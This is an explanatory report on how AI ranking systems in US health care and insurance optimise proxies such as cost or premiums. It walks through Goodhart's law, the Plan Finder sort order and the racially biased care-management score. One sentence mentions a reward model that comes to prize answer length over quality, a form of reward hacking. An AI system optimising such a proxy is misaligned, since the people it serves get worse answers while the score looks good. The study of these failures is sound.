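# Auditing what AI ranking systems optimise in health care and insurance

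## Ranking systems and what they are built to optimise

A ranking system is software that scores items or people, then sorts them by score or acts on those above a cut-off. American health care and health insurance depend on many such systems. Insurers use them to find members who may need extra help, check requests for treatment and flag unusual bills, according to KFF's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and Health Policy* (2026), an overview from a health policy research organisation. Shopping sites use them to rank insurance plans, and search engines use them to rank medical web pages. A high rank can bring a patient a call from a nurse or an insurer a sale, while usually nothing happens for those far down the list.

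No database records how badly a patient needs help or how well a plan will suit a household over the coming year. The people who build a ranking system therefore set the software to predict or maximise something they can measure, such as cost, clicks or commission. A measure that stands in for the goal is called a proxy. Proxies often work tolerably well, but software can predict or maximise a proxy correctly and still serve the goal badly. To detect this, an auditor has to know how the ranking system works, who chose its proxy and how proxies fail.

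### Some insurance terms

Medicare is the US government's health insurance for people aged 65 and over and for some younger people with disabilities. Members can choose traditional Medicare, in which the government pays doctors and hospitals for each service, or Medicare Advantage, in which it pays a private insurer to cover them. In *Medicare Advantage in 2026*, Freed, Biniek and colleagues (2026) count 35 million people in these private plans, 55 percent of those eligible. The average person can choose among 39 plans, according to *The Medicare Advantage program* (2026), a yearly status report by MedPAC, the commission that advises Congress on Medicare.

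The government pays the insurer a set amount per member, regardless of how much care the member uses. MedPAC expects the average to be $16,242 in 2026. If the amount were the same for everyone, insurers would lose money on sick members and profit from healthy ones, so Medicare pays more for members whose recorded diagnoses predict higher costs. This is called risk adjustment, and the number used to adjust the payment is the member's risk score.

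Prior authorization is approval that a patient or doctor must get from the insurer before the plan covers a treatment. Insurers use it to check that the treatment is medically necessary and to hold down spending.

Brokers help people choose and join a plan, and insurers pay them for each enrolment. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs Medicare, caps that pay. In most of the country, the 2027 cap for a Medicare Advantage plan is $725 for a member's first year and $363 for each renewal year (Mulcahy, 2026, *Contract Year 2027 Agent and Broker Compensation Rates, Referral/Finder's Fees, Submissions*). The caps for a plan that covers only drugs are $130 and $65, so a broker can earn more than five times as much for a Medicare Advantage enrolment as for a drug-only one.

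### How a list comes about

Suppose a hospital group runs a care-management programme, in which nurses phone patients, arrange appointments and sort out their medicines. It has enough nurses for 3 percent of its patients and must choose which ones to enrol. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025) describes the general form of a system for making this choice. The inputs, X, are the hospital group's records on each patient, such as age, diagnoses, prescriptions and past bills. The target, Y, is the quantity to predict, for instance the patient's medical costs next year. Engineers fit a model to old records that contain both X and Y. The model then gives every current patient a score, R(X), which is its estimate of Y for someone with those inputs. The programme takes everyone whose score exceeds a threshold, t. Here the number of nurses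 determines t. In other settings, an organisation sets t by weighing the harm of missing a patient who needs help against the cost of helping one who does not.

Many systems compute several scores and combine them with weights. For example, the hospital group might score patients from 0 to 100 on predicted cost and again on predicted risk of a hospital stay. One patient scores 90 for cost and 40 for hospital risk, and a second scores 60 and 80. With a weight of 0.7 on cost and 0.3 on hospital risk, their totals are 75 and 66, so the first patient ranks higher. With equal weights, the totals are 65 and 70, and the second patient ranks higher, although neither model has changed. What the system optimises therefore depends on the weights as much as on the models, and the weights may be set by a manager who did not help train either model.

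The Plan Finder on Medicare's website lists plans without using a learned model. A user enters a zip code, a list of drugs and up to five pharmacies, and the site calculates what each local plan would charge. The list has no cut-off, but its order has a similar effect because few people will study 39 plans with equal care. A user guide by the Westchester Library System (2026) gives the current default order as "Lowest drug + premium cost". This too is a weighted sum, in which a dollar of premium counts the same as a dollar at the pharmacy. The site also shows a star rating for each plan, but quality does not affect the default order and changes the list only if the user applies a filter.

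The weights were different in autumn 2019, when a redesigned Plan Finder began listing the plan with the lowest premium first, according to Associated Press' *Medicare drug plan finder can steer seniors to higher costs* (2019). The old version had sorted by total cost, so CMS had in effect cut the weight on drug costs to zero. A reporter entered six common medicines for the Washington, D.C., area and got 29 plans, the first with a premium of $13.20 a month. When the list was re-sorted by total cost, the top plan had a premium of $25.80 a month but cost about $5,800 a year less overall, because it added about $150 in premiums and saved nearly $6,000 on drugs. This one search gives an idea of how much a sort order can cost someone, but it cannot show how often the default misled people.

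The last part of the system is how people respond to the list. Nurses may skip names they think the model got wrong, and patients may not pick up the phone. Liu and colleagues cite the Epic Sepsis Model, hospital software that warns of a life-threatening reaction to infection. In an outside evaluation, it raised alerts on 18 percent of hospitalised patients but missed 67 percent of those who had sepsis. Staff who receive that many warnings may stop acting on them, including the correct ones. Responses also affect the data. If the nurses keep a patient out of hospital, that patient's costs fall, and engineers may train the next model on the lower figure.

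### Goal, target and operating target

Three different things can go by the name of a system's "objective", and different people set them.

The intended goal is what the ranking should serve. The programme's sponsor sets it, sometimes in a law or contract and sometimes only in a general statement of purpose. The goal of the patient list might be to help the people who need it most, and the goal of the plan list might be to help people find affordable coverage that suits them.

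The target is the measurable quantity that engineers train a model to predict, or set the software to maximise. Whoever builds or configures the software, which may be an outside vendor, chooses the target. The choice often depends on which data are available. Hospitals and insurers keep detailed billing records to get paid, so they have cost data, but not illness data, for every patient. Liu and colleagues argue that cost prediction should be seen as a natural result of how institutions collect data, not as a naive mistake. It can still do harm. KFF recounts that one commercial care-management algorithm gave Black patients the same scores as healthier white patients because it used spending as a proxy for need. CMS had a different kind of reason for putting premiums first in 2019. Its user testing had found that premiums were the cost people recognised. The agency also said then that total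 out-of-pocket cost mattered at least as much, particularly for people who take prescription drugs, which implies that the default order did not follow the agency's own view of the goal.

The operating target is a figure that staff or contractors must hit, or are paid to hit, when they use the score. Managers or whoever writes the contract set it. A care-management team told to enrol 200 patients a month will tend to work down the list towards people who answer the phone. Brokers can face similar targets. InsuranceNewsNet's *Proposed Medicare Advantage regulations would impact broker, FMO compensation* lists pay that depends on enrolment volume or quotas among the terms that CMS meant to ban from broker contracts from 2025. The ban is not in force. Mulcahy notes that a federal court in Texas struck down the new broker-pay provisions in August 2025 and that the government did not appeal. A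 broker can therefore have an honest plan list on the screen and a quota that encourages different recommendations.

### Four ways a proxy fails

The general name for the problem is Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart, who wrote in 1975 about statistical patterns that break down once officials try to use them to guide policy. The best-known wording comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." This slogan doesn't explain why the measure fails, and it covers several different mechanisms. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) separates four. In its basic model, which resembles a patient list, someone has a goal, G, but can observe only a proxy, M, and accepts every case in which M is at or above a cut-off, c.

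**Noise.** A proxy is the goal plus some error, so selecting for high values of the proxy also selects for high values of the error. On a patient list ranked by expected cost, some people will be near the top because of one expensive operation that cured them. Manheim and Garrabrant call this "regressional" and regard it as the most basic of the four and unavoidable, because every inexact measure has some error. *Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"*, an online reply to an earlier version of the classification, would reserve the name Goodhart's law for things that go wrong unexpectedly and treats plain noise as an irreducible error beside the point of the law, though it acknowledges that the effect can be larger than intuition suggests.

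A proxy can track the goal over the ordinary range but stop tracking it at the extremes. This can happen because its designers saw too few extreme cases or used too simple a formula, or because a different process governs those cases. Drug-plan premiums are a likely example. In the middle of the range, a lower premium may be a fair sign of a cheaper plan. At the bottom, the premium may be low because the plan leaves out one of the customer's drugs. A Medicare specialist at the National Council on Aging warned the Associated Press that the 2019 Plan Finder could return such plans. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares the contrast between noise and extremes to the one between interpolation and extrapolation, and adds that failure at the extremes is harder to foresee because the change is sharp. One remedy is to choose an option with a high proxy value that is still within the range where someone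 has checked the relationship.

A proxy and a goal can be correlated although neither causes the other, and changing the proxy then leaves the goal unchanged. Garrabrant's *Goodhart Taxonomy* (2017) gives the example of a person who avoids the doctor because people who hear no bad news about their health tend to be healthy. The same failure could occur if an insurer used low spending as a sign of good health and then tightened prior authorization. Spending would fall, and so would the scores of members who went without treatment, but nobody would be healthier. This could happen even if the insurer misunderstood nothing, because its own action would change what low spending means. Liu and colleagues make a related point about models trained on a mixture of past policies, which can go wrong as soon as the policies change. Similarly, if informative AI answers tend to be long, a model that scores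 answers may come to use length as a sign of quality, and *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) describes how selection by such a score would yield longer answers that are no better. According to Garrabrant, one can recognise the causal failure because it appears when one forces the proxy up, but not when one only selects cases where the proxy is already high.

**Gaming** occurs when people learn what the proxy is and exploit it for their own goals. An insurer that knows a plan list sorts by premium can lower its premium and recover the money through copays, the fees a patient pays at each purchase or visit. In risk adjustment, an insurer or provider can raise its payment by upcoding, which means recording more diagnoses, or more serious ones, than a patient's condition supports. Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish cases where people who already have a different goal exploit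 how the selector chooses from cases where the selector creates the motive by paying people according to the proxy. They call the second kind a cobra effect, after a story about colonial India in which a bounty on dead cobras led people to breed cobras. Risk adjustment fits this pattern because the payment formula makes a diagnosis worth money.

Garrabrant suggests that keeping the proxy secret may protect it against ordinary human gaming. In health care, secrecy also prevents patients and regulators from checking what the system is built to optimise.

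### What noise costs: the top 3 percent

A numerical example of the noise case uses the earlier hospital group, which can help 3 percent of its patients. It assumes that the group's score and the patients' true need are jointly normal, so each follows a bell curve and average need rises in a straight line with the score. It also assumes that their correlation is 0.7, where 0 would mean no linear relation and 1 a perfect one. Distances in score and in need are each given below in that quantity's own standard deviations, the usual unit of spread.

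On a bell curve, 3 percent of people lie more than 1.88 standard deviations above the mean. Their average score is the height of the curve at the cut-off divided by the share of people above it, or 0.0680 / 0.03 = 2.27. When score and need are jointly normal, the expected need at a given score is the correlation times the score. The patients on the list therefore average 0.7 × 2.27 = 1.59 standard deviations above the mean on need.

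So the list looks like a group 2.27 standard deviations above the mean, and in need it is a group 1.59 above. If the hospital could rank by need itself, it would get the full 2.27. Only about 35 percent of the patients on its actual list belong to the neediest 3 percent. The same calculation for other cut-offs gives:

| Share selected | Average on proxy | Average on goal | Gap | Correlation within the selected group |
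|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.80 | 0.56 | 0.24 | 0.51 |
| 10% | 1.75 | 1.23 | 0.53 | 0.37 |
| 3% | 2.27 | 1.59 | 0.68 | 0.32 |
| 1% | 2.67 | 1.87 | 0.80 | 0.29 |
| 0.1% | 3.37 | 2.36 | 1.01 | 0.25 |

The gap is always 30 percent of the average score, so it grows as the cut-off rises. A patient can reach a moderately high score on need alone, but most patients reach a very high one only with a large error in their favour as well. A stricter cut-off therefore selects more strictly for errors. The correlation between score and need is 0.7 across all patients but 0.32 among the top 3 percent (last column), so a nurse who works down the list from the top is not following need very closely.

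The score is still useful. In the table, average need in the selected group rises each time selection tightens, and Garrabrant points out that when noise is the only problem, the option with the highest proxy value is still the best bet. The hospital can then use a second measure, with errors unrelated to those of the first, to check how much need it has really found.

Much of this comfort depends on the bell curve, on which very large errors are very rare. Medical bills may instead be heavy-tailed, meaning that extreme values are much more common than on a bell curve, because one accident or transplant can cost more than years of ordinary illness. Suppose 1 percent of the same hospital's patients have a huge one-off bill that puts them at the very top of the ranking but is unrelated to how much help they need now. These patients fill a third of a top-3-percent list, and average need on it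 falls from 1.59 to about 1.13. On a top-1-percent list they take every place, and average need is no higher than in the whole patient population.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) prove more general results of this kind in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*. They treat the proxy as the goal plus an error and study how the correlation between proxy and goal within the selected group changes as selection becomes stricter. If the errors are normally distributed, the correlation falls towards zero extremely slowly. If the goal has a fixed range and the errors follow an exponential distribution, which has a thicker tail than the normal, stricter selection eventually brings no further gain. They call this weak Goodhart. If the errors follow a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's, the correlation among the highest scorers becomes negative and stricter selection does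 harm, which they call strong Goodhart.

They also draw a rough rule from the thick-tailed cases: it may be counterproductive to select a share smaller than √(1/ρ² − 1), where ρ is the overall correlation. At a correlation of 0.9, that means taking about half of all candidates, and selecting the top 1 percent safely would require a correlation of 0.99995. At 0.7 the formula gives more than 100 percent, so no cut-off would satisfy the rule. The rule does not apply everywhere, since it is largely irrelevant to normally distributed errors and the main proofs assume that the size of the error is independent of the level of the goal. A later paper, *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025), sets out to formalise the same distinctions without that assumption. For a patient list, a correlation over the whole population is therefore weak evidence about the top few percent, and someone has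 to look at the records of the patients in that group.

### Auditing a target

An auditor checking accuracy takes the target as given and measures how close the predictions come to it, whereas an auditor checking the target works out which quantity the ranking follows and then tests whether that quantity serves the intended goal. A system can be very accurate and still have a poor target. For example, the 2019 Plan Finder could have listed every premium correctly and still ranked first a plan that cost $5,800 too much.

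With a learned model, the two audits can use the same scores. If patients with a predicted cost of $20,000 go on to cost $20,000 on average, and the match is as good at other values, the model is well calibrated. This means that predicted and observed values agree on average among people with the same score, and an auditor checking accuracy would find little to criticise. An auditor checking the target would compare the same scores with a measure of illness that does not come from bills, such as laboratory results or blood pressure readings. If patients with equal scores are unequally ill, predicting cost more accurately will not help them.

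Organisations usually test accuracy. Liu and colleagues observe that developers benchmark most of these systems on prediction alone, and that some systems predict well but fail to improve health or other outcomes. El-Mhamdi and Hoang stress that a test on a fixed set of old records also cannot detect what changes once the system is in use. An auditor can find noise, and sometimes failure at the extremes, in old data, but not gaming by people who have learned the proxy or a causal link that the system's own use has broken. The auditor therefore needs records from after the launch and has to repeat the test from time to time.

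An audit of a target also requires a stated goal, which an audit of accuracy does not. Disagreement is often about the goal. One person may want a plan list to find the lowest yearly cost, while another cares most about keeping the same doctor, and an order that serves the first can fail the second. For patient lists, Liu and colleagues point out that an organisation may want to reserve help for the most vulnerable or give it to those who would benefit most, often without having discussed which, and they argue for making the choice explicit. An auditor who finds no stated goal has to name one and report the result against it. The auditor also needs separate evidence of the operating target, from contracts, quotas and pay schemes, because a test of the software alone would miss a broker's bonus or a nurse's monthly enrolment figure.

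## Predicting cost in place of health need

The care-management algorithm that KFF describes is a much-studied example of a ranking system with a poor target. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) tested it unusually thoroughly because they had its scores, the data used to produce them, the quantity it predicted and the patients' later medical records. Researchers outside a company seldom see more than a system's outputs, so they can document an unequal result but usually have to guess at the cause.

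### The score and the patients

The software belongs to a class of commercial tools that, by industry estimates, score about 200 million people in the United States each year. Health systems and insurers use it to choose patients with complex health needs for care-management programmes. Its inputs come from a year of insurance claims and include age, sex, type of insurance, diagnoses, procedures, medicines and detailed costs, but not race. It is trained to predict each patient's total medical spending in the following year.

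Obermeyer and colleagues studied the primary care patients treated under risk-based contracts at a large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015. Under these contracts, a hospital can gain or lose money depending on the cost of its patients' care. The main sample had 6,079 patients who identified as Black and 43,539 whom the researchers classed as white, with about 100,000 patient-years of data in total. All the patients had insurance, 71 percent through commercial plans and 29 percent through Medicare.

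The hospital applied two cut-offs to the score. Patients above the 97th percentile automatically became candidates for the programme. For those above the 55th percentile, the patient's doctor received some background data and considered whether the programme would help.

The researchers' main measure of illness was the number of active chronic conditions in each patient's hospital medical records. At the 97th percentile of risk scores, Black patients had 4.8 conditions on average and white patients 3.8, a difference of 26.3 percent. At equal scores, Black patients also had higher blood pressure, more severe diabetes, worse kidney function, more anaemia and higher cholesterol. The gap in HbA1c, a measure of average blood sugar over recent months, was 0.6 percentage points. Obermeyer and colleagues calculated from earlier research that a gap of this size implies a 30 percent difference in the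 risk of death.

They then ran a simulation to express the gap as places on the programme. It replaced a white patient above the cut-off with a sicker Black patient below it, and repeated the swap until the patients at the margin were equally ill. With the cut-off at the 97th percentile, the Black share of the automatic candidates rose from 17.7 to 46.5 percent. The 46.5 percent figure shows how large the gap is, but it doesn't predict what a better model would achieve, because the swaps rely on the illnesses patients turned out to have in the year the score covers, which nobody knows at enrolment.

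### The same score, two tests

The comparison can be written as a formula. Let R be the score, H health need and C cost, and let E[H | R = r, A] be the average need of people in group A whose score is r. The score treats groups A and B alike on need if, at every score r,

E[H | R = r, A] = E[H | R = r, B].

The matching test for cost is

E[C | R = r, A] = E[C | R = r, B].

The commercial score failed the need test but nearly passed the cost test. At the median score, later costs were $5,147 a year for Black patients and $4,995 for white patients. In the top 5 percent of scores, the figures were $35,541 and $34,059.

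Both results can hold because hospitals and insurers spend different amounts on Black and White patients with the same illness. Obermeyer and colleagues found that Black patients cost an average of $1,801 less a year than White patients with the same number of chronic conditions, and $1,144 less than those with the same particular conditions. Black patients had lower costs for inpatient surgery and outpatient specialists, and higher costs for emergency visits and dialysis. Lack of insurance cannot explain this, since everyone in the sample was insured. Other research suggests several causes, including poor transport, inflexible jobs, distrust of the health system and discrimination by doctors. The researchers could not determine how much each cause contributes, but the cost test would not detect the gap in any case.

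A score can predict cost correctly for two groups and still understate one group's health need relative to the other's. Suppose that a person's care costs C = k × H dollars, where H is their number of chronic conditions and k is the spending per condition in their group. If the score predicts cost correctly for both groups, care for people with score r costs r dollars on average in either group, and the score passes the cost test. These people have r / k conditions on average, so the score passes the need test only if k is the same for both groups. Otherwise, the group with less spending per condition has more conditions at every score, by a factor equal to the ratio of the larger k to the smaller.

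This error is consistently in one direction for one group, unlike the noise in the earlier bell-curve example, so a model that predicts cost more accurately also reproduces the error more accurately.

### A worked example

Suppose two equally ill groups have 100 people each, and care costs $2,000 per chronic condition in group A and $1,500 in group B. A programme takes everyone with a predicted cost of at least $9,000, and the model predicts cost without error.

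| Chronic conditions | People in each group | Cost in group A | Cost in group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 40 | $8,000 | $6,000 |
| 5 | 30 | $10,000 | $7,500 |
| 6 | 20 | $12,000 | $9,000 |
| 7 | 10 | $14,000 | $10,500 |

The programme admits people in group A who have at least five conditions, but people in group B need at least six. It therefore takes 60 people from group A and 30 from group B. Those admitted from group A have 5.7 conditions on average, and those from group B have 6.3.

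If the programme filled the same 90 places by number of conditions, it would first take the 60 people with six or seven. It could then draw lots among the 60 people with five for the remaining 30 places. On average, 45 people from each group would get in, raising Group B's share from a third to a half. The new ranking would predict cost less well.

The spending gap in the example is close to the one in the hospital data. If Black and white patients at the 97th percentile cost the same, then 4.8 conditions in a Black patient cost as much as 3.8 in a white patient. Spending per condition for Black patients is then about 79 percent of the white level, compared with 75 percent for group B in the example.

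### Changing the label

Machine-learning researchers often call a model's target its label. Label choice bias arises when a model predicts the wrong quantity, even if it predicts that quantity well. To see how much the label mattered, Obermeyer and colleagues trained three new models on the hospital's data with the same method and the same inputs, again without race. One predicted total cost, one predicted avoidable cost (from emergency visits and hospital stays), and one predicted the number of chronic conditions that would flare up during the year. They tested the models on a third of the data, which they had held back from training.

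For the patients in each model's top 3 percent, the table gives their percentage of all costs, their percentage of all conditions, and the percentage who were Black.

| Label | Total costs | Avoidable costs | Active chronic conditions | Black patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5 | 18.7 | 10.5 | 14.1 |
| Avoidable cost | 14.2 | 21.5 | 13.0 | 21.0 |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1 | 18.2 | 14.8 | 26.7 |

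Each model did best on its own label, but the differences were modest, and a developer comparing the models on accuracy might have considered any of them acceptable. The Black share of the top group varied much more, nearly doubling between the first model and the last. The rise to 26.7 percent is a better guide to what a hospital could gain by changing the label than the simulated 46.5 percent, because these models used only information available in advance.

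Doctors' judgement did little to correct the ranking. Of the patients who joined the programme, 19.2 percent were Black. Random selection among people with similar scores would have given 18.3 percent, and the difference was not statistically significant. Selecting the same number of patients by predicted chronic conditions would have given 29.2 percent.

After finishing their analysis, the researchers contacted the manufacturer, which repeated it on its own national data covering 3,695,943 commercially insured patients. By one measure, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. The researchers and the manufacturer then kept the existing model but replaced its label with an index that combined predicted health and predicted cost. The excess fell to 7,758, a reduction of 84 percent, even though the index still included predicted cost.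 The percentage is more informative than the count because the count depends on how many Black patients were in the data.

### The label audit

Some of the same researchers later turned the method into a procedure that hospitals and insurers can follow. *Algorithmic Bias Playbook* (Obermeyer, Nissan and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes an algorithm's "ideal target", the intended goal stated precisely enough to measure, from its "actual target", the quantity it predicts.

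Staff begin the audit by listing every algorithm that the organisation uses or is developing, including simple scoring rules, because any number that informs a decision counts. Many people do not think of the tools they use as algorithms, so the auditor asks open questions about how they make decisions. Searching the medical records system for variable names containing words such as "score", "risk" or "predict" can find others. A senior executive takes responsibility for the list, with help from a committee that includes people outside the technical team.

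The second step is to screen each algorithm, starting with its actual target and its ideal target. In the *Playbook*'s main example, a team leader says that the software predicts "risk". The auditor learns only from the developer's promotional material that it predicts next year's medical costs. To establish the ideal target, the auditor asks what decision the score informs, and learns that the team uses it to offer extra help to patients whose health is likely to get worse. The auditor writes down both targets and judges how much a mismatch could harm particular groups.

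Other algorithms have similar mismatches between what they are meant to predict and what they predict. A clinic may want to know which patients will choose to skip an appointment, but train its model on every missed appointment, including those of patients who had no way to get there. A model meant to predict new disease may instead predict a diagnosis code on a bill, which also depends on the doctor and the hospital's billing practices.

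The auditor then chooses groups to compare. If the records don't include race, the auditor can estimate it statistically from surnames and addresses, although the estimates are more reliable for groups than for individuals. The auditor first checks whether the people in the training data resemble the people the organisation now scores, and then whether groups with equal scores have equal values of the actual target. For the care-management score, this second check is the cost test, and the score would do well on it.

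To test the label itself, the auditor draws a graph:

1. Sort patients by score and divide them into bins, such as tenths or hundredths, along the horizontal axis.
2. For each group, plot the average value of the ideal target in each bin, with error bars.
3. If the lines are hard to compare by eye, test the difference statistically among the patients above the cut-off that the organisation uses.

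If the lines separate, people with the same score have different health needs. No single variable fully measures health, so the auditor redraws the graph with several measures, such as chronic conditions, blood pressure and laboratory results.

The right comparison also depends on the decision. In an emergency department, a quick assessment uses few resources, while leaving a critically ill patient to wait can be fatal, so an auditor should focus most on how many critical cases the system misses in each group. Working with one academic medical centre, Obermeyer and colleagues asked emergency doctors and nurses which conditions they would least want to miss. They report that the existing triage method caught these conditions much more often in white patients than in Black patients.

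In the third step, the organisation retrains a biased model on a label closer to the ideal target and redraws the graph. If no such label exists, it can collect one. For example, a model trained to find people with high blood sugar may treat everyone without a test result as healthy. One partner organisation instead trained its model only on people who had taken the test, applied it to everyone, and planned to send home testing kits to untested people whose predicted blood sugar was high. An organisation that can neither retrain nor replace a model should suspend it. The last step is to make the work permanent through regular audits, a record of both targets for each model, a way for staff to report concerns and a team that responds to them.

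The *Playbook* draws on work with hospitals, insurers and government agencies, and reports that algorithms predicted the wrong target far more often than they predicted the right one poorly. This finding reflects experience with partners who approached the researchers or agreed to take part, and the *Playbook* does not give a count. The audit also requires scores linked to patients' health records, so it is mainly a method for people inside an organisation.

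### Where the cost score goes wrong

The original researchers could not publish patients' records, but they released synthetic records generated to resemble the real ones. Modenesi, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Where Is a Prediction Model Miscalibrated, and for Whom?*, used 48,784 of these synthetic patient-years to look for errors that an overall average would hide. They compared the commercial score with two models of their own, which used the same inputs and method, but one was trained to predict cost and the other the number of active chronic conditions. They converted all three outputs into a predicted number of conditions to compare each with the recorded number.

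They sorted patient-years into five groups whose medical histories predicted similar illness, without using race or sex. Across all patients, the converted commercial score predicted an average of 1.35 conditions, close to the 1.36 observed, because errors in different groups cancelled out. It predicted 0.78 too few conditions in the group with high blood pressure and many earlier conditions, which made up a third of patient-years, and between 0.19 and 0.72 too many in the four healthier groups. A second grouping isolated the 3 percent with kidney disease and the most earlier conditions. For them, the score predicted 4.3 conditions, while the records contained 7.7.

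Some of the racial gap therefore comes from a failure that affects sick patients of both races. About 49 percent of Black patient-years were in the high-blood-pressure group, compared with 33 percent of white patient-years. Within that group, the score still understated Black patients' illness by 0.61 conditions more than white patients', compared with 0.65 over the whole sample.

Changing the label removed most of the racial gap. Of the two purpose-built models, the one trained on conditions had a gap of 0.13 conditions, which was 0.47 smaller than the gap in the one trained on cost. Modenesi and colleagues also found that the cost model overstated women's illness by 0.73 conditions more than men's, as one would expect if women's care costs more per recorded condition. The model trained on conditions had no such gap, and the commercial score had only a small one. An auditor who checked race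 alone would have missed this effect of the label. These figures describe the synthetic records and may not match the hospital's real patients exactly.

### When extra inputs make the ranking worse

Developers often give a model every available input, expecting useless ones to do no harm. Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024), in *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*, prove that extra inputs can do harm when the label is a proxy. When cost is the proxy for need, they can improve the prediction of cost while worsening the prediction of need.

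In the two-group example, suppose the model's only input is the number of conditions each person has. Because the groups are the same size and equally ill, it predicts the average cost of $1,750 per condition for everyone. Five conditions give $8,750 and six give $10,500, so people in both groups now need six conditions to reach the $9,000 cut-off. If the developer adds each person's past spending, the model can account for group A's higher costs. Its cost predictions become perfect, and the gap between the groups returns.

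Their theorem states the general condition. Compare a model that uses inputs X with one that also uses Z, both trained to predict the proxy as well as possible. Measured by average squared error against the true outcome, adding Z changes the error by

V − 2K.

V is the improvement in predicting the proxy, and it is never negative. K is the covariance between the new predictions and the true outcome among people with the same X, averaged over all values of X. The extra inputs improve predictions of the true outcome only if K is more than half of V. In the example, the number of conditions already determines need, so past spending adds no information about it. K is therefore zero, and adding past spending worsens the prediction of need by as much as it improves the prediction of cost.

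A simpler rule applies when Z is a single input that enters the model linearly. A developer should leave Z out if, among people with the same X, it is positively related to the proxy and negatively related to the true outcome, or the reverse. Applying this rule requires some knowledge of the true outcome, which developers often lack. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues suggest measuring the true outcome for a sample of people, or testing how the choice of inputs holds up under a range of plausible assumptions. If the proxy differs from the true outcome only by independent noise, the usual advice is correct and more information generally helps.

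They compared two models trained to predict future cost on the synthetic care-management data. The larger used 150 inputs covering demographics, current health and past spending, while the smaller used only the 128 that described current health. At every programme size they examined, the smaller model selected more Black patients and more patients who went on to have at least three chronic diseases. The demographic inputs include race, which the commercial algorithm never used, so the comparison does not show how much of the harm came from past spending alone.

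This qualifies some advice in the *Playbook*, where Obermeyer and colleagues tell auditors to concentrate on the target because a model with a biased target will be biased whatever its inputs. The choice of inputs can still change how much of that bias appears in the ranking, which matters to a hospital whose vendor will not change the target. If the model does predict the right quantity, the *Playbook* says race or zip code may be worth including because they can make its predictions more accurate.

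### Screening labels with AEquity

*Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases in Health Care* (Gulamali, Sawant and colleagues, 2025) proposes a measure called AEquity to warn developers, before they train a model, that a label is unsuitable. It relies on an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses data and then reconstructs them.

For each label and each racial group, the developer trains the network on samples of different sizes and records its error in reconstructing the patients' data. The developer then fits a curve to these errors and calculates an AEquity value from the curve's second derivative, which measures how sharply it bends. A higher value generally means that the group is harder to learn and needs more or better examples. If Black and white patients with the same label have very different values, the label may apply to different kinds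 of patient in each group. The developer would then choose the candidate label with the smallest difference.

Gulamali and colleagues tested this on 1,024 patients from the 2019 data, half of them Black and half white. Among patients at high risk by total cost, the AEquity values of the two groups differed by 0.47. The values are on a base-2 logarithmic scale, so the estimated number of examples needed was about 1.4 times as high for one group as for the other. Among patients at high risk by chronic conditions, the difference was indistinguishable from zero. The results therefore supported using chronic conditions as the label, as the original study had, but with about 3 percent of the available data. Among low-risk patients, the groups differed under every label, though least under chronic conditions.

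AEquity compares how hard the groups are for a model to learn, which is different from how much care they need. Two groups could have the same AEquity value even if one was much sicker, so a good result cannot replace comparing the groups' need at equal scores. The care-management test was also easy because the researchers already knew which label had caused the problem. They acknowledge that the method cannot pinpoint the cause of a bias and that someone still has to identify a trustworthy label.

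### Objections to the finding

A payer may have good reason to predict cost. Obermeyer and colleagues call the choice reasonable, because care-management programmes aim partly to save money and expensive patients might offer the largest savings. The Society of Actuaries judged ten widely used algorithms, including this one, by how accurately they predicted cost. If an insurer wants to know how much to set aside for next year's bills, cost is what it needs to predict, so there is no label choice bias.

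The argument for predicting total cost is weaker when the score decides who gets a nurse. Nurse programmes save money mainly by preventing the crises that put people in hospital, while spending more on primary care and help at home. They can save little on a patient whose treatment is expensive but unavoidable. A payer trying to save money would therefore do better to predict avoidable cost. The top group selected by a model trained on avoidable cost accounted for 21.5 percent of those costs, compared with 18.7 percent for the total-cost model, and included more Black patients. A payer could still prefer this model to one trained on chronic conditions, depending on what it thinks the programme is for. None of these labels measures how much the programme would help a particular patient.

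Counts of illness are proxies too. A chronic condition enters the record only if the patient sees a clinician who diagnoses it, and even blood pressure is known only for people who come in to have it measured. A simple count also gives a mild condition the same weight as a severe one. *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* (Adebamowo, Adebamowo and colleagues, 2026) lists a documented diagnosis as a proxy for disease and warns that a label may reflect a lack of testing. Obermeyer and colleagues accept in the *Playbook* that their health measures have some bias.

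If Black patients have more undiagnosed illness than white patients, the original finding of 4.8 conditions against 3.8 at equal scores underestimates the true gap. Underdiagnosis is a bigger problem for the remedy of selecting patients by recorded conditions. Suppose that in the two-group example doctors record every condition in group A but only five out of six in group B. A programme that admits people with five recorded conditions will take group A at five real conditions and group B at six, as the cost cut-off did. An audit against recorded conditions would not detect this difference. Modenesi and colleagues point out that, in general, an audit cannot detect bias in the outcome it uses as its standard. Laboratory results help because they do not depend on a clinician's judgement in the same way, and testing people who rarely see a doctor helps more.

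The original study also covered only one hospital, with insured patients and data from 2013 to 2015. The manufacturer's check is the main evidence that the problem was wider. It covered far more patients, from across the country, but the manufacturer ran it and the published account gives only one measure of the gap. Obermeyer and colleagues say they have since replicated the result with other partners, but give no figures. The three later analyses cannot show whether the problem was wider, because they all use data from the same hospital.

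When a programme ranks people by predicted cost, accurate predictions will put a group too low on the list if that group receives less care for the same illness. The size of the gap depends on local spending, so another hospital cannot assume that its gap is also 26 percent. It has to use its own records to compare how ill the groups are at equal scores.

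## Ranking patients by risk or by expected benefit

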